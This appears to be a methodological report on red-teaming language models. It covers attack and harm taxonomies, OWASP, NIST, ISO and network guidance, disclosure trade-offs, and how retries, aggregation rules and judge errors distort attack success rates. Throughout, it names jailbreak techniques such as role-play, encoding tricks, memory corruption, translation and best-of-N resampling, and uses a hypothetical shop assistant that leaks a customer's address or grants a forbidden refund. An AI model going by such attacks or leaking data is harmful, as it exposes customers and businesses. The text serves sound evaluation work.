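The MLCommons attack taxonomy puts the finding under overt carriers because the tester used role-play. That label doesn't show that the finding involves an address or privacy. The taxonomy wouldn't cover the finding if the tester had simply asked for the address, since a plain request isn't a jailbreak, or had worked up to it over several messages, since multi-turn attacks are out of scope.

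### What gets lost in translation

Organisations often want to convert results from one taxonomy to another, for instance to satisfy a regulator who uses different categories. They do this with a crosswalk, a table that assigns each category in one list to a category in another.

The simplest loss of information occurs when a conversion merges categories. A team that converts AIR 2024 results to AILuminate would presumably put unauthorised access, data misuse and data breaches all under privacy. A reader with only the converted totals could not separate the three again.

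Crosswalks also differ in where they put the boundaries between categories, and two from 2026 classify the kind of failure the shop found differently. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) matches AILuminate's hazards to the risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and places privacy violations under "cyber offence". *DANGERLENS* (2026), which sorts prompts from several benchmarks into eight dimensions, keeps non-technical abuse of personal data separate from digital compromise. The leaked address would therefore count as a cyber failure in the first but not in the second. Neither choice is unreasonable, but the two sets of "cyber" results are not directly comparable.

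*DANGERLENS* also saves a lot of work by giving each prompt the new label of its old category instead of relabeling prompts individually. This is harmless if every prompt in the old category belongs under the same new label. But if a "privacy" category contains both a request for someone's address and a request for software that steals passwords, both prompts get the same new label and one of them is mislabeled.

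Matching risk categories by name can give a different result from matching them by definition. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy has a category called information hazards. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gives its definition as the risk of a system predicting private or safety-critical information that is in its training data or can be inferred from it. The shop's assistant took the leaked address from a live database, so someone who reads the definition would leave the leak out, even though the category's name seems to cover it.

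Categories of harm can't be mapped onto categories of technique because, as Maple and colleagues point out, one technique can produce many kinds of harm and several techniques can produce the same harm. They reject the OWASP and NIST lists for their own purpose because such lists put very different techniques under one heading. A developer who reads a report of 20 failures under "data leakage" can't tell whether to work on role-play or on disguised text.

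The remedy is to give each attack two labels, one for the harm and one for the technique. But the 12 AILuminate hazards and 17 MLCommons mechanisms make 204 combinations, so the shop's 100 goals would cover fewer than half of them even if each one tested a different combination. The team has to choose which combinations to test, and its totals will depend on that choice.

### How the same transcripts give different totals

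To see the effect on a report, suppose 30 of the shop's 100 goals are to obtain someone's address. Testers try 20 of them through role-play and 10 by asking directly, and they succeed at three in each group.

A team with a pure list of harms files all 30 goals under privacy and reports six failures, a rate of 20%. Another team, using a mixed list like the one in *Design Behaviour Codes*, files the role-play goals under jailbreaking and the other ten under leakage of personal data, where it reports three failures, a rate of 30%. From the same transcripts, the second team reports half as many privacy failures but a higher privacy failure rate. If a third team allows two labels per failure, it counts the three role-play leaks twice, and its category totals add up to nine failures instead of six.

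None of these teams has made a mistake. They all have the same overall success rate, so it is safer to compare than any category total if they tested the same goals. To compare categories, they would have to share their goals and verdicts and relabel each one using a single list of categories.

### Prompts that don't fit their label

Even a perfect set of risk categories doesn't help if the prompts in them test something else. Measurement theorists say a test has content validity when its items represent what the test is meant to measure. A driving exam made up of questions about car prices would lack content validity, even if examiners marked the answers consistently.

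Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had published as harmful in a large comparison of jailbreaks. The set has ten prompts in each of 16 categories, which come from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. When Chu and colleagues sent each prompt once without a jailbreak, the success rate was between 31% and 52%, depending on the model, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. These rates suggest that either the models were remarkably unsafe or the prompts were not very harmful. One of the adult content prompts asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies would forbid.

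Chouldechova and colleagues checked each of the ten prompts labelled political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. The policy banned political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one prompt, would be borderline for seven, and would not break it for two. They give no such count for the other 150 prompts.

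Most of the problem comes from how the prompts are worded. Many begin with "Can you", and a model can truthfully answer yes without doing anything the policy forbids. One asks for campaign materials for various demographic groups but omits the word "political", and Meta's Llama 3 answered it as a question about marketing. In the sample answers that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused only one of the ten requests, the one that clearly violated the policy. A judge that counts any cooperative answer as a successful attack would still score the model badly.

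Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks succeeded most often in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at a rate of over 80%, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. If one attack method is tried on ten prompts, 80% means eight successes, and at most one of the eight can be a clear violation. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that Chu and colleagues' claim is misleading because the measurement behind it is invalid.

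Their ratings also depend on judgement. The policy also forbade "facilitating" campaigns, so a strict reader might count general advice as a violation and reclassify several borderline prompts. Both prompts in the "not a violation" group got that rating partly because the test stopped after one reply. In each case, Llama 3's reply was a request for more details, and it might have written the material next. If seven prompts in ten are this debatable, the category can't be used to measure how often a model breaks the policy.

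Another problem with comparing categories is that nobody has calibrated the difficulty of the prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving someone a beginner's test in adult content and a graduate-level one in hate speech. A gap between the scores may reflect the questions more than the model. They accept such comparisons if the prompts in each category represent what users really ask, because the rates then show how often the system misbehaves in practice. A later benchmark that imports prompts by category, as a crosswalk allows, also imports these faults.

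### One shared taxonomy or many local ones

Whether everyone should use the same taxonomy is a live dispute, and the people on each side have different uses in mind.

MLCommons (2026) argues for a shared taxonomy of attacks because organisations with informal collections each test a different set, often without saying what it contains. Maple and colleagues add the best argument for a shared list, which is that an apparent gain in safety may otherwise come from a change in the mix of attacks. Suppose role-play works on the shop's assistant 40% of the time and encoding tricks work 5% of the time. A test with equal numbers of each gives a success rate of 22.5%. If only a tenth of next year's attacks use role-play and the rest use encoding tricks, the rate falls to 8.5%, although the assistant is exactly as vulnerable as before. With fixed categories and a separate rate for each, the shop would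 see that neither rate had changed.

There is a similar case for sharing a list of harms. AIR 2024 aims to give companies that operate under several governments a common language, but companies that use the same word may not mean the same thing by it. In its comparison of company policies, no single policy names more than six of the 11 kinds of harassment in AIR 2024, so two companies can both say that they test for harassment while testing for mostly different kinds.

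The argument for local taxonomies is that each organisation has to adapt general risk lists to its own product. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) uses the example of an aerospace parts manufacturer, which may not care about hateful content but could face serious safety problems if a model invents technical details. *DriveSafe* (2026) adapts general lists for driving assistants, with a four-level taxonomy whose lowest level consists of concrete failures that testers can check through user interactions. The kitchen shop would also have to adapt a general list, because its most expensive risk is probably a wrongly granted refund and the closest category in AILuminate is "non-violent crimes".

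Differences in law strengthen the case for local taxonomies. Chinese rules treat disrupting social order as a risk, but the EU and US documents in AIR 2024 don't mention it. The AIR 2024 paper describes as censorship China's efforts to make companies prevent acts such as "undermining national unity". A worldwide list that included such categories could count political criticism as a harm, while one that omitted them would be of limited use to a company that must obey Chinese law. All three jurisdictions recognise only a small part of the taxonomy. The paper puts the number of shared risks at seven but then names ten, out of 45 categories at that level.

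Language and culture matter for attacks as well as harms. Maple and colleagues' MLCommons scheme excludes multilingual attacks and conversations of more than one turn. It would therefore exclude all 1,364 hostile multi-turn conversations in Italian that Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2026) compiled for *Guarding the Guardrails* and labelled with their own taxonomy. MLCommons recognises the problem to some extent, as its *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* sets "globally relevant and culturally grounded" evaluations as a goal for the organisation's multimodal work, which covers inputs such as images.

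A local list leaves out any risks its writers haven't thought of. Teams can check for such gaps by including an "other" category and seeing how much ends up there. In the *Safety Nudges* field study, a language model put only 1.4% of the issues it identified into "other". A low figure suggests that the list has few gaps, but it doesn't show that the model chose the right category for the remaining 98.6%.

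Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a way to resolve the dispute in their account of measurement theory. They argue that testers measuring toxic speech in Canada need one definition broad enough for both English and French, but different procedures for the two languages. Identical procedures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. Teams could likewise share a taxonomy's definitions and write their own goals. The shop could keep "wrongly granted refund" as its working category and attach a label from a shared list to each goal.

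This compromise probably suits techniques better than harms. Role-play is much the same technique whether it targets a shopping assistant or a driving assistant, so a shared list of techniques loses little. Harms depend much more on the product and the law, so a shared harm label is useful mainly as a supplement to the local one.

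## Written procedures and standards for red teaming

Two teams with the same software and the same list of harms still have to decide who attacks, for how long and what to write down. Several organisations have published voluntary procedures for this. Some are lists of questions for the team to answer, while others prescribe a sequence of steps or specify what the final report should contain.

### A list of questions

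In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues made an early attempt to get teams to record their choices. They examined six exercises, including tests of Microsoft's Bing Chat and OpenAI's GPT-4 and a public event at the hacker convention DEF CON, and found no common standard for disclosure. Only three of the six led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and of those, only the Anthropic study by Ganguli and colleagues came with its full set of attacks. Organisers usually disclosed their spending on crowdworkers but not on experts.

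Researchers have written a question bank that covers three phases of a red-teaming exercise. Before the exercise, the team states its threat model, which model version it will attack, what guardrails are in place and how it will assess success. During the exercise, it records who the attackers are, what instructions, tools and access they have, and how much time and computing power they get. Afterwards, it records who will see the report, what the exercise cost and who has to fix the problems.

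Some of these answers would never appear in a software log. In the six exercises, for example, crowdworkers with little time tended to stay in risk areas where attacks were easy, so harder areas may have gone untested. A reader who knows about the time limit will put less trust in a low failure count there.

The bank sets no minimum for any answer, so a team that gives its attackers 20 minutes and one that gives them six weeks can both fill it in completely. One question is whether anyone could reconstruct or reproduce the activity, and a team can answer no. The bank also has no questions about the judge's errors or the aggregation rule, so it might not explain why the kitchen shop's two teams reported 6% and 78%. Feffer and colleagues left testing and improving the bank to future research.

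### OWASP's eight phases

OWASP, which publishes the Top 10 for LLM applications, prescribes an order of work. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) named four areas to examine: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour while running. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated 20 October, has eight phases. The security company NeuralTrust (2026), which contributed to the manual, described them in July, when the draft was open for public comment. Applied to the shop, they look roughly like this:

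1. **Planning.** The team sets objectives, finds people with the right skills and agrees on rules of engagement. The shop might forbid attacks on real customers' orders.
2. **Reconnaissance.** Testers gather information about the target's design and defences. They may infer which family of models is behind the assistant from the way it refuses requests.
3. **Attack surface mapping.** Testers chart every point where someone could reach or influence the system, such as the chat window and the order database. They then compare the chart with lists of known threats to produce a test plan.
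4. **Exploitation.** Testers carry out the attacks, which the manual groups by the kind of harm they target.
5. **Persistence.** Testers check whether an attack can outlast one conversation, for instance by corrupting the assistant's memory, and whether it can lead to forbidden actions such as a refund of 500 euros.
6. **Impact assessment.** The team works out what data leaked, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is on a consistent scale.
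7. **Reporting.** The team calculates measures such as the attack success rate and pass@k, which here means the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
8. **Remediation.** The team pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it. It also adds successful attacks to the automated tests that developers run when they change the software.

The sixth phase adds a severity rating, which a success rate doesn't include. The seventh still leaves many choices to the team. NeuralTrust mentions no standard value for k in pass@k, and if an attack works 5% of the time on each independent attempt, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. NeuralTrust also lists recall and the false-positive rate among the measures, without explaining whether they describe the judge or the target's own filters. A high false-positive rate in the judge inflates the success rate, while a high rate in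 the filters means the assistant blocks innocent customers.

Most of the judgement comes in the second and third phases. If two teams reach different conclusions about which company's model the assistant runs on, they will probably draw up different plans and try different attacks, even though both have followed the manual. To reproduce one team's test, the other would need that team's chart and plan as well as the manual. The saved attacks from the eighth phase are the easiest part to repeat, but replaying them only shows whether the system is still vulnerable to old attacks.

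The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) is a similar government procedure. It includes examples of the documents a team should produce, and its first version already had a separate step for keeping records during the attacks. Keeping records at that stage is important because testers who write up their work from memory are likely to forget some failed attempts, and omitting them makes an attack look more reliable than it is.

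### Hiring someone else to do it

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, published in early 2026, is meant to help companies that buy red-team tests distinguish serious testing from a package of well-known jailbreaks. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, good signs include reproducible tests over several turns of conversation, new findings, and human checks of the most severe ones. Bad signs include promises of complete coverage and scores with no explanation of how the vendor calculates severity or how someone else could reproduce the result.

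These criteria help a buyer check one vendor's work, but not compare two vendors. A buyer who rewards custom attacks and new findings will get a different test from each vendor. OWASP is right to warn against vendors who pass off stock attacks as their own, but a stock set that every vendor runs and openly labels as stock would give the buyer at least one figure to compare.

Logs that make a test repeatable can also expose private data. OWASP wants vendors to keep logs detailed enough to replay a multi-step attack exactly. It also wants buyers to ask how long the vendor keeps sensitive prompts and outputs, and whether it shares them with other companies. If the shop's assistant leaks a customer's real address, the log kept as evidence will contain that address. Deleting the log protects the customer but makes the finding harder to check. The shop could avoid the problem by testing on a copy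 of its database filled with invented customers.

### The ISO standards are still drafts

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are working on two documents that could eventually give red teams a formal standard. They registered the first, TS 42119-7, as a project on 15 April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It will offer guidance on planning, carrying out and documenting red-team tests of any kind of AI system, in line with the ISO/IEC 29119 software testing standards where appropriate. In March 2026, Serbia's standards institute still listed it at stage 20.00, which means the responsible committee has added the project to its work programme.

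The second, TS 42119-8, covers the quality and safety of systems that take text prompts and return text, with red teaming as one of the methods. In June 2026 it was also at stage 20.00, although ISO/IEC noted that a working group had prepared a draft. Its scope includes requirements as well as guidance, so it may be stricter than the first document. It also builds on the first document, so a delay to the first could delay the second.

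Singapore is the main promoter of TS 42119-8. IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026) reports that Singapore hosted a committee meeting in April 2026, attended by more than 35 national bodies, and presented the specification there as a way to make results more reproducible and comparable across organisations and countries. IDM calls it an international standard, but "TS" stands for technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects still under development. IDM adds that ISO standards usually go through several years of review and voting, so a team that wants a procedure now has to use one of the others.

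### What NIST asks evaluators to report

In January 2026, NIST released a draft called AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) describes it as preliminary guidance for technical staff who test language models. The draft covers how to choose a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them), run the test, and analyze and report the results. The comment period closed on 31 March. NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version, and a document from an international network of AI institutes still linked to the initial draft in July.

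The draft is mainly about measuring what models can do. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to structured tasks with answers that evaluators can verify, and less suited to subjective or changing ones. Much red teaming is of the second kind. The reporting advice carries over well all the same. NIST wants evaluators to state what they set out to measure and how they will use the result, to give confidence intervals or standard errors, and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. (A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, deals with the statistical models.)

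Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) objects that the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. It argues that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, and the researchers used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. The argument also applies to red teaming. Suppose two shopping assistants both have an attack success rate of 20% on 100 goals. The first fails on the same 20 goals every time. The second has a 20% chance of failing on each goal, so the set of failures changes between runs. The first assistant's rate will be identical in every run with those goals, while the second's will vary with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The shop using the first assistant also knows exactly what to fix. A single run can't distinguish the two cases, and neither can several runs if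 the team publishes only the average.

For this reason, NIST's suggestion to report results for individual tasks as well as totals is helpful. The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat it as a precondition for judging safety. When they examined transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations in every model they tested, which they could not have learned from the final scores alone.

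NIST has since released another draft, AI 200-2, and took comments on it until 6 October 2026. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to design assessments for their own needs. Customising may make the tests more useful to each organisation, but there is no obvious reason two customised assessments would be comparable.

### The institutes leave red teaming out

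The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, the document that linked to the NIST draft, in July 2026 for outside evaluators. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Japan. *Best Practice* excludes red-team testing, including automated versions such as checks on whether a model refuses harmful requests.

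They give no reason specific to red teaming, only the general one that automated evaluations will probably be among the first that new evaluators run. They say they may cover the excluded types in later publications. The exclusion isn't quite complete, because evaluators who try to get round a model's safeguards should document their methods and the results.

Much of the advice would suit a red team unchanged. Evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the exact code version and all settings. They should also keep full logs of the target's answers and the judge's assessments, and document how they combine repeated trials.

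Two other recommendations would change how red teams work. First, the network wants evaluators to score all models in the same way, but allows them to adapt the prompts to each model if the aim is to find out the best it can do. For a red team, this would mean using the same judge for every target and the strongest attack available for each. The resulting attack success rates would be comparable as measures of worst-case behaviour only if the team put equal effort into each target, so the team would have to report that effort.

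The second is to develop prompts on one set of tasks and report results on another. An attacker who refines a method on the same goals that appear in the report will tend to overstate how well it works on new ones. As a rule of thumb, the network suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. However, if the shop's team kept only 25 of its 100 goals for the final test, the standard deviation of a 20% success rate would double from 4 to 8 percentage points. The team would need to write more goals to regain that precision.

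The network's document and the NIST draft agree on most points, but their agreement is weak evidence that either is right, because the two are not independent. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) explains that a NIST centre founded the network and contributed to its discussions, and the network's document refers readers to the NIST draft throughout.

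### What each document covers

Canada's Department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED), a member of the same network, discusses disclosure in more detail in *What information should AI evaluators share?* The post covers adversarial tests as well as ordinary benchmarks. The table below compares it with the other documents. The table's entries for the OWASP documents and the NIST draft are based on public descriptions by their publishers and by NeuralTrust, Help Net Security, Smith and the Princeton researchers. A dash means that the document or description doesn't mention the item.

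| Item | Feffer and colleagues | OWASP manual | OWASP vendor criteria | NIST AI 800-2 draft | International Network | ISED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | yes | objectives and known threats | realistic threat models | purpose of the test only | purpose of the test only | purpose and context of use |
| Target version | version and guardrails | map of the system | — | test settings | version, provider, settings, safeguards | version, settings, prompts |
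| Instructions | instructions to attackers | rules of engagement | — | — | prompt templates | prompts |
| Attack budget | time, computing power, money, expertise | attempts, through pass@k | — | trials per task | trials per task | one attempt or many |
| Judge | success criteria only | — | severity method, human checks | scoring settings | settings, logs, check against humans | model and prompt, or human rubric |
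| Aggregation rule | — | success rate, pass@k | explanation of scores | totals and results per task | yes | formula or code |
| Uncertainty | — | — | — | yes | yes | yes |
| Raw logs | — | successful attacks | logs for replay | transcripts, as emerging practice | full logs | depends on the audience |

The documents for red teams give more detail on the attacker and the system, while those about measurement give more on scoring and statistics. A team that followed only the question bank could report a rate with no margin of error. With only the NIST draft, it could calculate that margin carefully without stating what kind of attacker it had in mind.

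### Interpreting a result and reproducing it

The items in the table are meant to let readers interpret a result and other teams replicate it. ISED lists both purposes among its reasons for sharing information. Interpreting a result takes much less documentation than replicating it.

Suppose the shop reports that attackers with only the chat window reached 20 of 100 goals, counting a goal as reached if any of ten attempts succeeded. It also gives the assistant's version, a margin of error, and the result of a human check, in which people agreed with 95% of a random sample of the judge's verdicts. A reader can work out roughly what the 20% means and whether to worry, but nobody could repeat the test, because the report leaves out the goals, attack texts and judge instructions.

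Conversely, the shop could publish a container with all its code, prompts and logs, and another team could run it and get 20% again. If the shop didn't state who the attacker was supposed to be or why it chose those goals, neither team could explain what the 20% means for customers.

Published reports often don't meet even the first standard. NIST notes that developers and researchers frequently leave out details that readers need to judge whether a measurement is valid, and it lists how to compare results from different evaluations as an open question. Careful developers also disagree about what belongs in a report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. The reports, from OpenAI,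 Anthropic and Google DeepMind, each included useful details that the other two left out.

A shared template would help with this, and ISED expects more evaluators to adopt one. It also warns that rigid rules can encourage developers to game the test. The risk is probably greater for rules about which attacks to run than for rules about what to record. A developer can train a model to resist a fixed list of attacks but gains little from knowing that the report must state the number of attempts.

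### How much to disclose

Full disclosure would make tests easiest to reproduce, but it could also give criminals working attacks. ISED warns that publishing everything about a jailbreak test would amount to a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers withheld specific findings about national security as too sensitive, and Anthropic was piloting a process for sharing them privately. The question bank allows a team to withhold or delay details if it justifies doing so.

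ISED's compromise is to vary the level of detail by audience. The public gets a general description that doesn't reveal the techniques. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluators, can get more sensitive material under controls. The developer gets the detailed findings so it can fix the problems. The shop, for example, could tell the public that role-play reached three of 20 address goals, give an outside evaluator the goals and prompts, and keep the full transcripts for its own engineers.

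Under this arrangement, the public can interpret the result but only insiders can reproduce it. This is reasonable when a test involves instructions for making a weapon. It is harder to justify when the test involves a shop's refund policy, because the worst outcome is a small financial loss and the shop has a commercial reason to keep failures quiet. ISED does say disclosure should be proportionate to the risk and evaluators should declare their relationship with the developer.

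Evaluators also have reason to keep test sets secret because a public set may end up in the training data of later models, which then do well on those questions without being any safer in general. ISED proposes keeping part of each set private and comparing a model's scores on the public and private parts. If a model resists 95% of the public attacks but only 70% of equally hard private ones, it has probably learned the public set. ISED suggests that evaluators would have to withhold a large proportion of each set to reduce this risk substantially, and calls the right amount an open question.

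Keeping prompts secret also makes bad tests harder to detect. Chouldechova and colleagues showed that most of the "political activities" prompts in a well-known jailbreak comparison didn't clearly break the policy in question, which they could do only because Chu and colleagues had published their prompts. For dangerous data sets, ISED suggests that evaluators describe how they built and checked the set, and says they may include synthetic examples. Neither would have exposed these faults, since synthetic examples only show what kind of prompt the evaluators intended to write. Publishing a random sample of the real prompts might have been enough to expose them.

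## When two attack success rates can be compared

The kitchen shop still has two reports on the same assistant, one with an attack success rate of 6% and the other with 78%. With better documentation, the shop would know how the two tests differed. It would also need to know which differences make the rates impossible to compare, and how much each could have changed the result.

Chouldechova and colleagues explain the problem with an example from medicine. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment survive for three. We couldn't conclude from these rates that the new drug is better, however many patients took part.

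A meaningful comparison of two attack success rates must meet two conditions. Conceptual coherence requires that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each rate measures its own quantity accurately. An attack success rate estimates the probability that the attacker in the threat model reaches a goal drawn from the population of goals, under the stated conditions and aggregation rule. Teams don't observe this probability directly, so they estimate it from a sample of goals and the verdicts of an imperfect judge. Error bars reflect the uncertainty from sampling, but they don't show whether two teams measured different things.

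### One response against the best of 392

Comparisons of attack success rates lack conceptual coherence more often than one might expect. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack method against a Llama 2 chat model and 0.31 for a leading rival. Their method leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings. They collected 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated only that one. For the rival method, they collected a single response per request.

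If a request has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. A method that nearly always fails on any one attempt could therefore still have a rate of 0.89. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude only that the two figures aren't enough to tell which method is better. They suggest giving the rival 392 tries as well, using the intermediate versions of the attack text that its search already produces.

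They also reran part of the study to find out how much the settings contribute. For each of 100 requests, they collected 49 responses at every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter chat model, the success rate for a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts, however, rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made some requests less likely to succeed and gave a small chance to others that had practically never worked. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but a small chance adds up over many attempts: 2% per attempt becomes 63% over 49. Most of the apparent power of the settings came from retrying. (A smaller Llama 2 chat model did become easier to attack on a single response as the temperature rose, so the settings can matter too.)

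### Different rules with the same name

Teams also use the same name for different aggregation rules. Suppose the shop's team has three prompt templates, which are fixed texts with a gap for the goal, and tries each template once on all 100 goals. Template A succeeds on 30 goals, template B on 20 others, and template C on another 10.

| Aggregation rule | What the rate describes | Result |
|---|---|---|
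| One attempt | a single try with a template picked at random | 20% |
| Any template | goals that at least one template reaches | 60% |
| Best template | goals that the most successful template reaches | 30% |
| Majority of templates | goals that at least two templates reach | 0% |

Chu and colleagues use "Top-1" for the kind of rate that is 60% here. Yu and colleagues, who developed another attack method, use it for the kind that is 30%. A reader comparing the two "Top-1" figures would wrongly think that the assistant had become twice as safe.

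The threat model determines which rule to use. The shop's attacker has an hour and can try all three templates, so 60% is the relevant figure. If the shop worries that one template will spread on social media and customers will copy it, 30% is closer. But 30% is probably still too high, because the team chose the best template using the same goals on which it reported the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat the rate on goals used for tuning and the rate on new goals as separate quantities.

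### Asking the same thing again

When an attack is compared with unmodified requests, both should get the same number of attempts. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attack methods, counting a goal as reached if any of about 50 attempts succeeded, but gave the unmodified requests only one attempt each. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times each to one of the same models, Llama 2 7B Chat, and got a success rate of 0.83. The best attack method in the original study had scored 0.88, with a margin of 0.04, and most of the others had scored below 0.6.

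The authors acknowledge that 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable by their own standard, because the two studies used different judges. They also set the temperature to 2.0, which is unusually high and tends to produce garbled text.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar test at a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running language models. They sent 50 unmodified requests to the same Llama model 100 times each. A simple check that counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success found at least one success for every request. The classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained, which Chouldechova and colleagues also used, put the rate at 80%. A language model with detailed scoring instructions put it at 50%, and one author who read the responses and used personal judgement put it at about 42%.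 Repeating a request therefore gets past this model's refusals fairly often, but the figure of 0.83 is probably also partly due to a lenient judge.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that changing the number of attempts can reverse which of two attacks ranks higher. Against the model Vicuna, an attack based on a fictional scenario succeeded on 32% of goals with one response per goal, while an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five responses, the fictional scenario succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%. The change also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The study covers only 50 goals and the researchers didn't repeat it, but changes this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

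Even when both methods get the same number of attempts, their ranking can depend on that number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested two methods on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One had the lower success rate with a single attempt but the higher rate with 15. If a team publishes its rates for one, ten and a hundred attempts, readers can choose the figure that fits the attacker they have in mind.

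### What judge errors do to a rate

Two tests with the same goals, attempts and aggregation rule can still give different rates if the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the team makes one attempt per goal and a share *a* of the responses truly meets the success criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of those responses that it correctly counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other responses that it counts as successes by mistake. Adding the correct verdicts and the false alarms gives

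expected ASR = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*).

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this formula to two equally unsafe systems, each with a true rate of 0.5. The judge is right about 80% of the responses from either system, yet the expected rate is 0.46 for one and 0.60 for the other. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the system with the lower score, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the other. The judge makes the same number of mistakes on both, but more of its mistakes on the second system are false alarms. A developer who checks only the judge's overall accuracy would miss this difference.

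A judge's errors can depend on the model being tested. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that their judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, which rarely happened with other models. Errors can also depend on the attack. When Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into less common languages, Vicuna often just translated the request back into English, as it did in 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed. The check for refusal phrases counts such a response as a success, so it overstates this attack's success rate more than those of other attacks.

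If the judge has the same TPR and FPR on both systems, the formula offers some comfort. Subtracting one expected rate from the other gives

difference in expected ASR = (TPR − FPR) × difference in true rates.

As long as the judge flags real successes more often than other responses, the less safe system will have the higher expected rate, but the gap between the systems will look smaller than it is. Suppose a patch halves the shop assistant's true rate from 5% to 2.5%, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. The expected rate falls only from 14% to 12%, so an effective patch looks like a minor improvement. The improvement is also harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the team would need about 700 goals per version with a perfect judge and about 3,500 with this one.

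A team that knows its judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

*a* = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This correction recovers 0.5 for both systems, which scored 0.46 and 0.60. When attack success rates are low, the corrected rate is very sensitive to the judge's estimated false positive rate. Suppose the shop's team measures 6.4% and believes its judge has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.02. The corrected rate is then 5%, but if the false positive rate is really 0.05, it is 1.6%. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want teams to report the judge's performance separately for each target and attack method, and to correct for the judge's errors where its error rates differ substantially.

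### Why the shop got 6% and 78%

Differences in the number of attempts and the judges' false positive rates could explain the shop's conflicting reports. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of truly succeeding, whatever the goal, and both teams use judges that catch 90% of real successes. The team that reported 6% made one attempt per goal, and its judge had a false positive rate of 2%. The team that reported 78% made ten attempts per goal, counted a goal as reached if the judge marked any of them as a success, and had a judge with a false positive rate of 10%.

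With one attempt, the expected rates for the two judges are

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.064, and 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.14.

With ten attempts, the attack on a goal fails only if the judge flags none of the ten responses, so the expected attack success rates are 1 − 0.936¹⁰ and 1 − 0.86¹⁰.

| | True rate | Judge with FPR of 2% | Judge with FPR of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt per goal | 5% | 6.4% | 14% |
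| Any of ten attempts | 40% | 48% | 78% |

The extra attempts alone would have raised the first team's figure from 6.4% to 48%, and the worse judge alone to 14%. Together they raise it to 78%, because every extra attempt also gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. An assistant that never leaked anything would still score 65% with ten attempts and the worse judge. Even a good judge produces this problem over enough attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a false positive rate of 1% over 50 attempts would count 39.5% of goals as reached when none were. A false positive rate of 10% is plausible, since *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* puts its own judges' rate at 37.9%.

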